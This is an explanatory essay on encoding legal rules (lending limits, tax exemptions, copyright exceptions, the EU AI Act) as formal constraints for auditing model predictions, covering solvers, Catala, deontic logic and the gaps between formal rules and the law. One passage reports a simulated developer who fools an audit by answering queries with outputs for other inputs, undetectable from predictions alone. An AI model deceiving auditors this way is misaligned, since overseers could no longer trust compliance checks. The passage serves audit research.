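# Encoding legal and regulatory rules as formal constraints for auditing model predictions

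## What it means to check a prediction against a rule

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to make or draft many decisions. Some of these models are classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", and others are language models, which produce text such as a treatment recommendation, an answer about a refund or a draft ruling. Most of this work is subject to written rules, such as statutes, clinical guidelines or a company's own policies. One way to check whether a model follows them is to rewrite the rules as logic or arithmetic and have a computer compare them with the model's outputs. A rule in this form is called a constraint, and it is precise enough for a computer to decide whether given facts and a given output satisfy it. Both the translation from ordinary language and its result are called formalization.

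Take an invented lending rule. A lender must not approve a loan to anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of monthly income, unless a guarantor has signed. The "unless" makes this a default rule, one that holds until an exception applies, and with a single exception it goes into logic easily:

(approve and debt > 0.40 × income) → guarantor

The arrow means "if, then". If the lender approves and the debt is over the limit, there must be a guarantor. Here are three decisions to test against this rule.

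| Applicant | Income | Debt | Share | Guarantor | Decision | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,000 | $1,400 | 35% | no | approve | satisfied |
| Ben | $4,000 | $1,900 | 47.5% | no | approve | violated |
| Cleo | $4,000 | $1,900 | 47.5% | yes | refuse | satisfied |

Cleo's refusal complies with the constraint, even though her guarantor should have helped her, because the constraint only forbids certain approvals and never requires one. A lender that refused everybody would also comply. Any complaint Cleo has must rest on another rule.

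### The output, the reasons and the model

To audit the model's outputs with the table, the auditor needs the application, the decision and one fact from outside the model, the guarantor's signature. The lender does not have to hand over the model.

An auditor should check the stated reason for a decision separately from the decision itself. Suppose the lender's letter to Cleo gives "debt too high" as the reason for refusing her. The refusal satisfies the constraint, but the stated reason misapplies the rule, because her guarantor lifted the limit. Debt may also have had nothing to do with the refusal. An auditor who can rerun the model can lower Cleo's debt to $1,400, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model still refuses her. If it does, lowering the debt was not enough to change the outcome, and the letter is at best incomplete.

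*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the output alone settles very little. A self-driving car enters a junction without right of way, apparently because the other car is signalling a turn, and the two collide. A reasonable car could have done this, but so could a reckless one or one built to cause crashes whenever it has an excuse. The reasonable and crash-seeking cars would even have the same verbal explanation, that moving ahead would probably not cause a crash and served the goal. Two hypothetical questions distinguish the three cars. The first is whether a different turn signal could have kept the car still. The second is whether the car would have waited, as if to bait the other driver, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. The answers are yes and no for the reasonable car, no and no for the reckless one,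 and no and yes for the crash-seeking one. To answer these questions, investigators need the program as well as its logs, much more than a lender has to hand over for the table above.

Auditing the model as a whole means asking whether it would ever approve someone in Ben's position. Answering that requires a proof over all possible inputs, because even a log of a million compliant decisions doesn't cover every application the model could receive. Judson and colleagues note that such proofs are impossible in general and often require too much computation where they are possible.

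The audited model may also differ from the one in use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) recalls the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently in tests than on the road. The paper proposes that the company prove cryptographically that an approved model produced a given output from approved data, without revealing the model. This proof establishes which model ran, but not whether its output was lawful.

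### One case, a pair of cases, a population

The debt limit is a constraint on one case. Ben's file is enough to show a violation, and nobody else's file matters.

Much of discrimination law does not fit this form. For example, a single file cannot violate the requirement that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. *Fairify* (2022) gives the usual definition, under which a model M is individually fair if no two inputs x and x′ agree on every unprotected attribute, differ on at least one protected attribute, and have M(x) ≠ M(x′). A looser version of individual fairness requires similar treatment for people with nearly identical relevant attributes, which *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) illustrates with loan applicants.

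A lender's log will rarely contain such a pair, but an auditor with permission to query the model can create one by resubmitting Ben's application with the sex changed. If the two predictions differ, the model violates the rule. Proving that no such mismatch exists is harder and generally requires access to the model's internals. *CertiFair* (2022) describes searching for mismatches by joining two copies of the network into one larger network that takes a pair of inputs, so that methods built for single inputs apply to the pair.

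A constraint on a population compares groups. It might require that approval rates for women and men differ by no more than five percentage points:

|P(approve | woman) − P(approve | man)| ≤ 0.05

Approval rates can be unequal even when the pair constraint holds. Suppose a lender applies the 40 percent limit to everyone, with no guarantors and without using sex. If 30 percent of female applicants and 15 percent of male applicants are over the limit, the lender approves 70 percent of the women and 85 percent of the men. Conversely, a model that treats as many men as women unfairly can show equal rates while treating many matched pairs differently, which is why *Fairify* uses the pair definition rather than equal rates for its guarantees.

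Checking a population constraint requires the least access to the model but the most data. The auditor needs either each person's group and decision or a table of totals for each group. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a Dutch investigation that used only counts of right and wrong decisions for each gender to assess a childcare-benefit fraud model. The investigation's findings served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. Small samples can make the wrong group appear disadvantaged. In the paper's simulations of a model that predicts reoffending, with a true gap of 7 percentage points between Black and White people, this happened in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 percent of samples of 500.

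Studies differ on how much closer access to the model helps an auditor. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that one audit of approval-rate parity took 191 queries on average when the auditor saw only decisions, 94 with the model's scores, and 77 with the raw values behind the scores. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found less benefit. They trained auditing networks to estimate the parity gap in 1,650 small classifiers. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them, whereas access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The two results are compatible if extra queries can make up for most of what an auditor loses without access, which seems right when the audit measures a difference between two averages.

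Checking only a model's predictions is not enough if the company might cheat. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector with access only to yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at catching this, whatever its data or size. It improved as it got access to more of the model's internals.

### What a solver does with the rule

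A person can check three applicants against one rule without special software, but checking forty rules with exceptions and thresholds requires it. The standard tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and arithmetic is one of the "theories".) Given the lending constraint, Ana's facts and the statement "approve", the solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, because they can all be true together. It can also supply values that make them true.

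The check still returns "sat" when "refuse" replaces "approve". Ana's approval and her refusal are both consistent with the rule, so neither follows from it.

For Ben, by contrast, the constraint, his facts and "approve" together give "unsat", because no assignment of values makes them all true. With "refuse" they give "sat". The rule and the facts therefore leave only one outcome open, and the claim "the lender refuses Ben" is valid, meaning that it is true in every situation that the rules and the stated facts allow. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a guide for users of its solver, states that a formula is valid precisely when its negation is unsatisfiable. So we can prove that the lender must refuse Ben by asserting that the lender approves him and deriving a contradiction.

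When the result is "unsat", an auditor will want to know which rule caused it. The solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that already contradict one another. Suppose the file also holds Ben's age, 34, and a rule against lending to minors. The core could consist of the debt rule, Ben's income, his debt, the missing guarantor and the approval, without the age rule. That is close to a finding a human could sign. However, a core can include statements that the contradiction doesn't need. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) describes a core as any subset that suffices for the contradiction, and the user has to turn on a separate option to get a minimal one.

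The difference between "consistent with the rules" and "required by the rules" is the easiest thing to get wrong in this field. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, train language models to use a solver, and they warn that a model which keeps collecting "sat" results on questions of proof may be verifying nothing beyond internal consistency. They sort the possible results for a claim into five kinds:

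- the claim follows from the rules and facts (Ben's refusal)
- the claim contradicts them (Ben's approval)
- the claim is possible but not forced (Ana's approval)
- the rules and facts contradict one another before any claim enters
- the solver reached no result, because it ran out of time or could not read the input

Rules that contradict each other in a particular case can mislead an auditor. If the lender's book also included "approve everyone with a guarantor" and "refuse everyone whose debt exceeds 45 percent", and Cleo fell under both, every query about her would return "unsat". A careless auditor could then "prove" both that the lender must approve her and that it must refuse her. Ganguly and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if the rules and facts are satisfiable on their own.

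The test an audit needs depends on the kind of rule. For a prohibition, it is enough that the prediction is consistent with the rule, as Ana's approval was. For an entitlement, the prediction has to follow from the rule. If a chatbot tells a customer that a refund is due, a "sat" result shows only that the policy does not rule the refund out. *ATA* (2025), a proposal for automated agents that decide insurance claims, uses the right test to prove that Alice is covered. It assumes that she is not and looks for a contradiction with the policy terms. But if it finds no contradiction, it treats her as not covered, even though failing to prove coverage is weaker than proving there is none. This in effect puts the burden of proof on Alice. An insurer may want that, but it is a policy choice rather than a consequence of the logic.

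### Compliance scores and false approvals

An audit of thousands of outputs usually produces a compliance score, which measures how often, or how far, the outputs satisfy a set of constraints. The three loans score two out of three if the auditor counts every applicant. They score one out of two if the auditor counts only applicants over the debt limit, which excludes Ana because her file doesn't trigger the rule, and zero out of one if only approvals over the limit count. A score that measures "how far" would instead record that Ben's debt is $300 over the limit. All of these scores are accurate, so a figure of 98 percent means little unless the reader knows which cases are in the denominator. A lender can raise the first version of the score just by attracting more applicants like Ana, even if no one is trying to game it.

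A false approval is an output that breaks the rule but passes the check. "Approval" here means passing the check, so refusing a loan can also be a false approval if some rule forbade the refusal. As Ganguly and colleagues write, "A solver checks only the artifact it receives." Suppose a clerk ticks the guarantor box on Ben's file by mistake. The constraint is now satisfied and the score rises to three out of three, though the loan is still unlawful. The same can happen if the rule meant a guarantor with a clean credit record and the formalization left out the credit requirement.

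Mathematical guarantees also depend on the facts being extracted correctly. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) prove that their checker's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always right, assuming that whatever extracts the facts from the text never mislabels or misses one. This is a strong assumption, because language models do part of the extraction in their experiments. False approvals raise the score, so they can't be detected from it. To find them, someone has to compare a sample of the outputs that passed with the original documents.

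### Checking afterwards, blocking, and training

All the checks so far happen after the fact. They take few resources and leave the model unchanged, but by the time they run, Ben already has the money. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing automated agents, states that an audit of this kind can document violations but cannot prevent them.

The same constraint can also be checked before an output takes effect. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish a monitor, which watches a system as it operates, from an intervening monitor, which changes the input or replaces the output when a violation looks likely. An intervening monitor might ask the model for another answer, add a reminder of the rule to its instructions, or hand the case to a safer model. A lender could send Ben's file to a loan officer. Blocking needs all the facts at the moment of decision, which is a problem if the guarantor's signature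 arrives a week later. It also suits constraints on single cases far better than constraints on populations. No single approval creates a gap between women and men, so there is no obvious output to block. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats such checks on deployed systems as a statistical problem of estimating the risk of violation as data come in.

The remaining option is to build the rule into the model. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, start from the observation that neural networks often fail to learn required properties from data alone. Their method adds the rule to the quantity that training minimizes:

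λ × prediction error + (1 − λ) × worst breach of the rule

At each step, the training procedure searches the inputs that the rule covers (here, applicants over the limit with no guarantor) for one on which the network badly violates the rule, and penalizes the violation. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and compliance with the rule. A penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. *HardNet* (2024) contrasts this approach with designs that build the constraint into the network's output layer, so that no output can violate it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, a "shield" layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero.

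A shield makes it impossible to approve Ben's loan as long as the file correctly records that he has no guarantor. If the clerk ticks the guarantor box by mistake, Ben would still get the loan. *CAffNet* (2026), which builds constraints into networks in this way, notes that its guarantees cover only the specified constraints and do not ensure that the list is complete.

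## Writing legal rules in a formal language

The lending rule fitted on one line because it had one threshold and one exception. Statutes are harder to formalize because they often state a general rule first and its exceptions pages later. They also impose duties, grant permissions, depend on dates and refer to other provisions, and officials apply them to files with missing information. The formal languages for writing law differ mainly in how they handle these difficulties.

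The classic experiment is the British Nationality Act 1981, which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated into Prolog, a programming language built from "if" rules. Simplified, their first rule is:

x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK on date y, the act was in force on date y, and a parent of x was a citizen or settled in the UK on date y

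A student with no expert legal help translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months. By the end of 1983, about 150 of the estimated 500 rules for the whole act ran on a small microcomputer. The program prompted the user for facts as needed and could list the rules behind its answer. For vague terms it gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

The experiment showed that a long statute could run as a program, but that nobody could translate it one section at a time. Under the act, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and another section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Someone can therefore gain a legal father years after birth, so the team had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent. The rules themselves also have dates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a provision applies as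 it stood on a given day, and that a later amendment can retrospectively change the law for that day.

Some cross-references were harder to encode, such as a clause covering people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. Prolog had no direct way to express this, so the team wrote a second set of rules for people who had died. They found this extremely tedious and noted that the drafter had used "but for" to avoid spelling those rules out.

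### Catala and the default expression

Exceptions are awkward in classical logic because a new fact can never overturn a conclusion already drawn, as *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) explains. If "debt over the limit" is enough to prove "approval forbidden", then approval remains forbidden even if the applicant finds a guarantor. The rule must therefore include every exception from the start.

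Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed with lawyers, has exceptions built in. Its basic unit is the default expression:

⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c ⟩

Here the e's are exceptions, j is a condition and c is the result that normally follows from it. There are four cases:

- Exactly one exception gives a value. That value is the result, and the program never looks at j or c.
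- Two or more exceptions give values. The program stops with a conflict error.
- No exception gives a value, and j is true. The result is c.
- No exception gives a value, and j is false. The result is "empty".

An exception can itself be a default expression, with exceptions of its own. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) interprets a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap in it. These interpretations do not always hold, because an empty result inside a larger expression only means that one exception did not apply, and a conflict may be the programmer's mistake rather than the legislature's.

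Merigoux and colleagues' main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the gain from selling one's main home, up to a cap. The cap is $250,000, or $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint return:

cap = ⟨ ⟨ | qualifying joint return :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

Suppose a couple makes a gain of $400,000 on the sale of their home. The inner expression gives $500,000 if either spouse has owned the home for long enough, both have lived in it for long enough, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years. That is the only exception with a value, so it becomes the cap and the whole gain is exempt. For a single seller with the same gain, the inner condition is false and its result is empty. The outer expression then gives the default cap of $250,000, which leaves $150,000 taxable.

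A later paragraph also gives the $500,000 cap to some widowed sellers. Suppose a programmer adds this as a second exception. A widow who sells in the year her husband dies and files a joint return for that year may meet the conditions for both exceptions. Catala would then stop with a conflict error, even though both exceptions give the same cap. To fix this, the programmer would have to rank the exceptions or narrow one of them.

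The statute also requires two years of ownership and residence. Catala, as published in 2021, had no built-in "year", so the programmer had to look up what a year means in this section (365 days, according to a tax regulation) and write 730 days. Another paragraph of the statute depends on whether the couple met the joint-return conditions immediately before one of them died, so the program has to run the same rule again as of an earlier date.

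Catala programs show each paragraph of the law next to its code, so that lawyers can check the translation. *CUTECat* (2024), a later paper on testing Catala programs, adds that a rule and its exceptions can be in different parts of the code, as they are in the statute. It is less clear how well lawyers can check such code. Merigoux and colleagues deliberately reversed one inequality sign in part of the section 121 program and showed it to 18 law students. After a short question session, seven were willing to certify that the code matched the law, although five of them had missed the error. The researchers call this result very encouraging for people with two hours' training.

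The strongest evidence for the method comes from French family benefits, whose rules are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Merigoux and colleagues wrote all of these rules in Catala and compared the results with the government's online simulator. Their test cases revealed no discrepancy. They then read the simulator's public source code, part of a project called OpenFisca, and found that it omitted article L755-12, which exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca corrected the error. Heydari and Leowald say the error was in the software that calculates actual payments, but the original paper reports it only in the simulator's code.

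### Obligations and permissions

Catala suits laws that calculate something, such as a tax or a benefit. Rules about conduct also need a way to express what someone must, may or must not do, and Heydari and Leowald propose adding this to Catala, along with better date arithmetic. Defeasible deontic logic already has it. ("Deontic" means concerning duties and permissions, and "defeasible" means open to defeat by a stronger rule.)

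Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, describe three kinds of rule. Strict rules, such as "a literary work is a work", have no exceptions. Defeasible rules hold unless something defeats them. Defeaters can block a conclusion but not establish one. For example, a disputed signature might stop a lender from concluding that there is a guarantor, without establishing that there is none. A separate list states which rule wins when two clash.

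A conclusion can be proved in this logic only if a rule supports it and that rule's premises hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a premise that fails or lose to a stronger rule. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) gives an example from Australian copyright law. One rule forbids anyone but the copyright owner from reproducing a literary work, and another permits fair dealing for research. When both apply to a researcher, no conclusion follows until someone ranks the permission above the prohibition.

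The logic can also express what must happen after a breach. Suppose a lender must refuse a certain loan and, if it approves the loan anyway, must report it. The notation is ¬approve ⊗ report, where ¬ means "not" and ⊗ means that the second duty arises only if the lender breaks the first. A plain constraint such as "if approved, then reported" would count the reported loan as fully compliant, so the audit would miss the original breach.

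LegalRuleML, a markup format that the standards body OASIS adopted in 2021, lets different programs exchange rules of this kind. It labels obligations and shows which rules override others, but a separate program must apply the rules to reach a verdict. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) cites a project that translated LegalRuleML into the input format of one such program, SPINdle. Cristani and colleagues credit LegalRuleML with broader compatibility, but they wrote the rules for their own experiment directly in the logic because the markup is wordier and harder to read.

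### The same rule in four notations

Here is the lending rule again: no approval when debt exceeds 40 percent of income, unless a guarantor has signed. I​n what follows, "over" means that the debt is over the limit. In Catala's core notation:

forbidden = ⟨ ⟨ | guarantor :- false ⟩ | over :- true ⟩

Ben is over the limit without a guarantor, so the exception is empty and the result is "true". The exception gives "false" for Cleo. Ana is under the limit, so the whole expression is empty and Catala uses "false", its default for yes-or-no conditions.

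In defeasible deontic logic, O marks an obligation and P a permission:

r1: over ⇒ O(¬approve)

r2: guarantor ⇒ P(approve)

r2 > r1

Answer set programming is a descendant of Prolog. A solver takes a list of rules and computes the "answer sets", which are the collections of statements that the rules support, with nothing unsupported added. Some languages for norms use it as their engine. One is InstAL, which according to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) expresses duties and powers and translates them into answer set programs. The lending rule becomes:

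violation :- approve, over, not guarantor.

The symbol ":-" means "if" here, and "not guarantor" means that the program cannot derive a guarantor. The plain constraint for an SMT solver is the one from the previous section:

(approve and debt > 0.40 × income) → guarantor

When the file is complete, approving Ben breaks the rule in all four notations, but approving Ana or Cleo does not. Only defeasible deontic logic distinguishes between approving Cleo, which the lender is expressly permitted to do, and approving Ana, which is not forbidden.

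They also differ in how easily they can be amended. Suppose the lender decides that a bankrupt guarantor doesn't count. In defeasible deontic logic, one adds a rule (over, bankrupt ⇒ O(¬approve)) and ranks it above r2, without changing the existing lines. In the SMT constraint, one has to replace "guarantor" with "guarantor and not bankrupt". This is easy here but much harder when the exception is forty pages away from the rule.

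Software can do the rewriting. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe their company's system, which compiles chains of the form "required unless B, unless C" into plain implications for an SMT solver. They applied it to two requirements of UK immigration law, among other rules. This lets them prove properties of the whole rulebook, for instance that no combination of answers leads to contradictory outcomes. It seems sensible to write the rules in a language with exceptions and check the compiled version, provided the compiler translates them correctly.

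### When a fact is missing

The four notations stop agreeing when the file is incomplete. Suppose the lender approves two more applicants, each with an income of $4,000. Dev has debts of $1,900, and the guarantor box is blank. Eve has no guarantor, and the debt figure is missing.

| Treatment | Dev (guarantor unknown) | Eve (debt unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set program as written above | violation | no violation |
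| Defeasible deontic logic | violation | no violation |
| Catala, with "guarantor" as a condition | violation | program stops |
| SMT constraint, blank left open | undecided | undecided |

The answer set program treats whatever it cannot derive as false, a convention known in Prolog as negation as failure. It therefore treats Dev as having no guarantor and marks the approval as a violation. It cannot derive that Eve's debt is over the limit, so the rule doesn't apply and the approval passes, wrongly if the debt is really $1,900. Under this convention, missing information about an exception can produce a violation, while missing information about a condition keeps the rule from applying.

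Catala stops on Eve's file because amounts, unlike yes-or-no conditions, have no default value. Stopping is inconvenient in a batch of 10,000 loans, but it does not let her loan through.

When a fact is missing, a "sat" result from the SMT solver no longer clears the approval of breaking a prohibition, as it did with complete facts. It means only that some value for the missing fact would make the approval lawful, which is true for both Dev and Eve. The auditor also has to check whether the known facts allow a violation. They do in both cases, so the verdict is "undecided" and someone has to find the missing document.

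Another mistake is to assert the constraint as if it were a fact. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989) illustrates this with a section of the nationality act that forbids the Secretary of State to deprive anyone of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. If the section is entered as an ordinary "if, then" statement, a program can conclude from any deprivation that the Secretary of State was satisfied, so the section constrains nobody. In the same way, a solver that is given Dev's debt, Dev's approval and the lending rule will conclude that Dev has a guarantor. To look for a violation, the auditor should give the solver the facts and the *negation* of the rule.

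Treating unknown facts as false can reverse a statute's meaning. Under the nationality act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues wrote this as a double negative: the infant is a citizen if it is not the case that the infant was not born to a qualifying parent (with a similar condition for the place and date of birth). Suppose nobody knows who the parents are. If both negatives mean "cannot be derived", the program fails to find a qualifying parent, concludes that there was none, and denies citizenship to a child the section is meant to protect. The inner negative must instead mean that someone has shown that neither parent qualifies. Their program therefore asks the user about the parents' status, but only after both parents have been identified.

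How to treat a blank depends on who has to prove what, which can vary between facts in the same rule. If a lender must document its guarantors, the blank in Dev's file can fairly count against it, but Eve's missing debt should not count as zero. Grimmelmann mentions PROLEG, a language designed for burdens of proof. The same choice arises for duties. If a lender must obtain proof of income and the file contains none, an auditor can call that a breach or first require evidence that the lender never obtained it. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, separate these two readings and note that any breach under the second is also a breach under the first.

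Another option is to show the gap in the result. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) gives every fact one of four values: supported, refuted, no evidence, or conflicting evidence. Under its definitions, Dev's approval still violates the prohibition, but the guarantor exception is marked "pending", so the auditor can see that the verdict depends on missing information. For Eve, the prohibition itself is pending. Conflicting evidence needs watching because it can remove a violation. If one document names a guarantor for Dev and another denies that there is one, the exception takes effect and the violation disappears, leaving only a warning in the diagnostics.

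Leaving facts open also takes more computing time. Yang and colleagues prove that their method reaches a verdict on fixed evidence in polynomial time, which means the work grows manageably with the size of the rulebook. But some questions about how missing evidence could change the verdict are NP-hard or coNP-hard, which means no known method answers them quickly in every case.

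## Where the formal rule departs from the law

The formalization gap is the difference between a formal rule and what the law requires. An auditor can look for a missing document, but a wrong constraint is harder to notice because the solver still returns a definite verdict. Heydari and Leowald, who propose a system for verifying legal reasoning in an extended version of Catala, concede that it would "faithfully verify a wrong conclusion" if someone encoded the wrong rule. The gap has several causes.

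### Six causes

Vague words are the most familiar reason a formal rule departs from the law. Under section 36 of Australia's Copyright Act 1968, a person can infringe copyright by authorising someone else's copying, and a court must consider whether that person took "any reasonable steps" to prevent it. A constraint can check whether a website operator sent a warning, but not whether the warning was enough. The section also uses the word "include" before its list of matters the court must consider, so the list is not complete. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) points out that code that treats such a list as complete wrongly narrows the law.

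Grammar can leave a rule open to more than one reading even when each word is clear. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. It makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, or categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. The last part could exempt police categorization in general, or only the preparation of police datasets. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalize the article. The models split about evenly on whether it bans a police system that categorizes people by race, and legal commentators disagree too. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) cite a two-sentence provision whose syntax allowed 48 readings, some stronger than others.

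Part of a rule's meaning may be in other provisions or in case law. Section 40 of the Copyright Act permits fair dealing for "research or study". In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), the court considered separately whether the activity was research and whether it was study. A coder who reads only the Act would not know to treat the two separately.

A rule can also depend on facts that nobody records. To decide whether copying for research is fair, a court must consider whether the copier could have obtained the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price. A university's copying log might list the title and the pages, but not whether the book was available to buy at the time.

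When the right fact is missing, programmers may substitute one they have. Australian welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the government's "robodebt" system estimated fortnightly income by averaging annual income from tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they claimed benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Witt and colleagues report that legal errors in the system led to hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

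Finally, a correct rule can go out of date. In 2005, Australia extended copyright in books from 50 to 70 years after the author's death, for works still in copyright. A program written in 2004 would now approve copying from an author who died in 1960, although those books are protected until the end of 2030. US lending rules changed in 2026. A court ruling can also make code obsolete without a change to the statute. Diver warns in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that people may rely on outdated results simply because a computer delivers them.

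### The Copyright Act experiment

Even trained coders can turn the same text into very different rules. Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants who had already encoded legislation together. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) gives the preliminary results, and the 2023 paper gives the details.

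In the first week, each assistant had up to 7.5 hours to encode four exceptions to copyright infringement in defeasible deontic logic. The exceptions were fair dealing for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting (sections 40, 41, 41A and 42). The assistants could not communicate with one another and encoded only the statute, not case law. In the second week, they encoded sections 31, 32 and 36, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it. They first spent two hours together agreeing on a list of terms, then wrote their rules separately.

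The researchers measured the similarity of two coders' work as the number of items they shared, divided by the average number of items per coder. For example, two of the coders defined 60 and 47 terms in the first week. Their similarity of 11.54 percent means that they had about six terms in common. The averages over all three pairs were:

| | Week 1 (no agreed terms) | Week 2 (agreed terms) |
|---|---|---|
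| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

"Cleaning" means that the researchers standardized capital letters and tenses, removed words such as "the", and repaired faulty rules where they could. Much of the difference in the first week was therefore a matter of naming. (The 2023 paper's introduction presents 4.27 and 57.64 percent as the similarity of rules, but its tables show that these figures are for terms.)

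The similarity of terms was almost bound to rise, because the coders had just agreed on them. The rise for rules is more interesting, but with only three coders and different sections each week, some of it may come from differences between the sections. Even after agreement and cleaning, most rules did not match.

Some of the remaining differences look stylistic but can change the result when a fact is missing. Section 31 gives copyright owners a right over certain commercial rentals of their works, but not for computer programs. One coder put "not a computer program" among the rule's conditions. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs and a ranking between them. The two versions agree when the file records the kind of work. When it doesn't, they differ because of how this logic usually treats negation. The single rule applies only if the work is proven not to be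 a program, while the general rule applies unless the work is proven to be one.

The coders also differed in how finely they divided the text. One made "purpose of research or study" a single term, and another used eight terms to separate research from study and lecturing from teaching. Witt and colleagues prefer the finer version because it fits *De Garis* better. The single term would give the same results, though, if the person applying it knew to consider research and study separately.

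Other differences matter more to an auditor. Section 40 lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote them as plain statements, which would not reveal that a decision-maker had neglected a duty. Two of the three printed versions also omit the fifth matter, how much of the work someone copied, although those coders may have covered it in another rule.

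*ICAIL 2021*, a blog report on the conference where Witt presented the experiment, objects that the researchers never fixed what the sections were supposed to mean. The percentages therefore cannot show whether two coders read a section differently or wrote the same reading in different ways. They also don't show whether different code behaves differently. The report suggests telling the coders how the rules should behave and then testing the code against that. This criticism seems right, because a similarity score does not distinguish a renamed term from a missing obligation.

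Vernie and Grabmair avoid the problem by comparing formalizations through the cases they decide. Here are simplified versions of the two readings of the AI Act:

A: banned if it infers race, unless it is dataset labelling or police use

B: banned if it infers race, unless it is dataset labelling

A solver searches for facts on which A and B give different verdicts. In this example it would find a single pattern, a police system that infers race and is not labelling a dataset. A language model then turns the pattern into a short story for a lawyer to judge. Across ten EU provisions, the researchers found that two formalizations could share most of their structure and still disagree on many cases. One weakness of the method is that a language model also matches concepts between the two formalizations. The researchers could check whether the matches were consistent, but not whether they were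 right.

### Which law can become code

Heydari and Leowald defend formalization with a distinction from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. According to Hart, a rule in general language has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt. "No vehicles in the park" clearly excludes cars. Bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial are in the penumbra, where a judge has to use discretion. Hart called this indeterminacy open texture.

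Lawmakers often want ambiguity. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people who disagree may all vote for an ambiguous text, and that open language can adapt to changing circumstances. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes words such as "fair" and "reasonable" as a way to give courts discretion, and argues that nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. If so, replacing "reasonable steps" with even a good checklist changes the law.

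Heydari and Leowald therefore offer two levels of guarantee. For deadlines, taxes and eligibility rules, they aim to prove that the result follows from the formalized law. For example, if a letter arrives on 31 January 2026 and German law gives one month to answer it, the period ends on 28 February because February has no 31st. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. A program can calculate this deadline without any discretion, although the parties may still dispute when the letter arrived.

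For open-textured questions, the verifier checks only the structure of the argument. One example is a US constitutional test for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. A language model answers five questions, such as whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. The verifier confirms that the model has answered all five consistently and in the right order, but it cannot confirm that the answers are correct.

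The structure of a formal rule can also be open to dispute. Under the encoded Commerce Clause rule, a regulation of non-economic activity is invalid regardless of the other factors. A verifier using this rule would be stricter than the Supreme Court, which said in *United States v. Morrison* (2000) that it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity.

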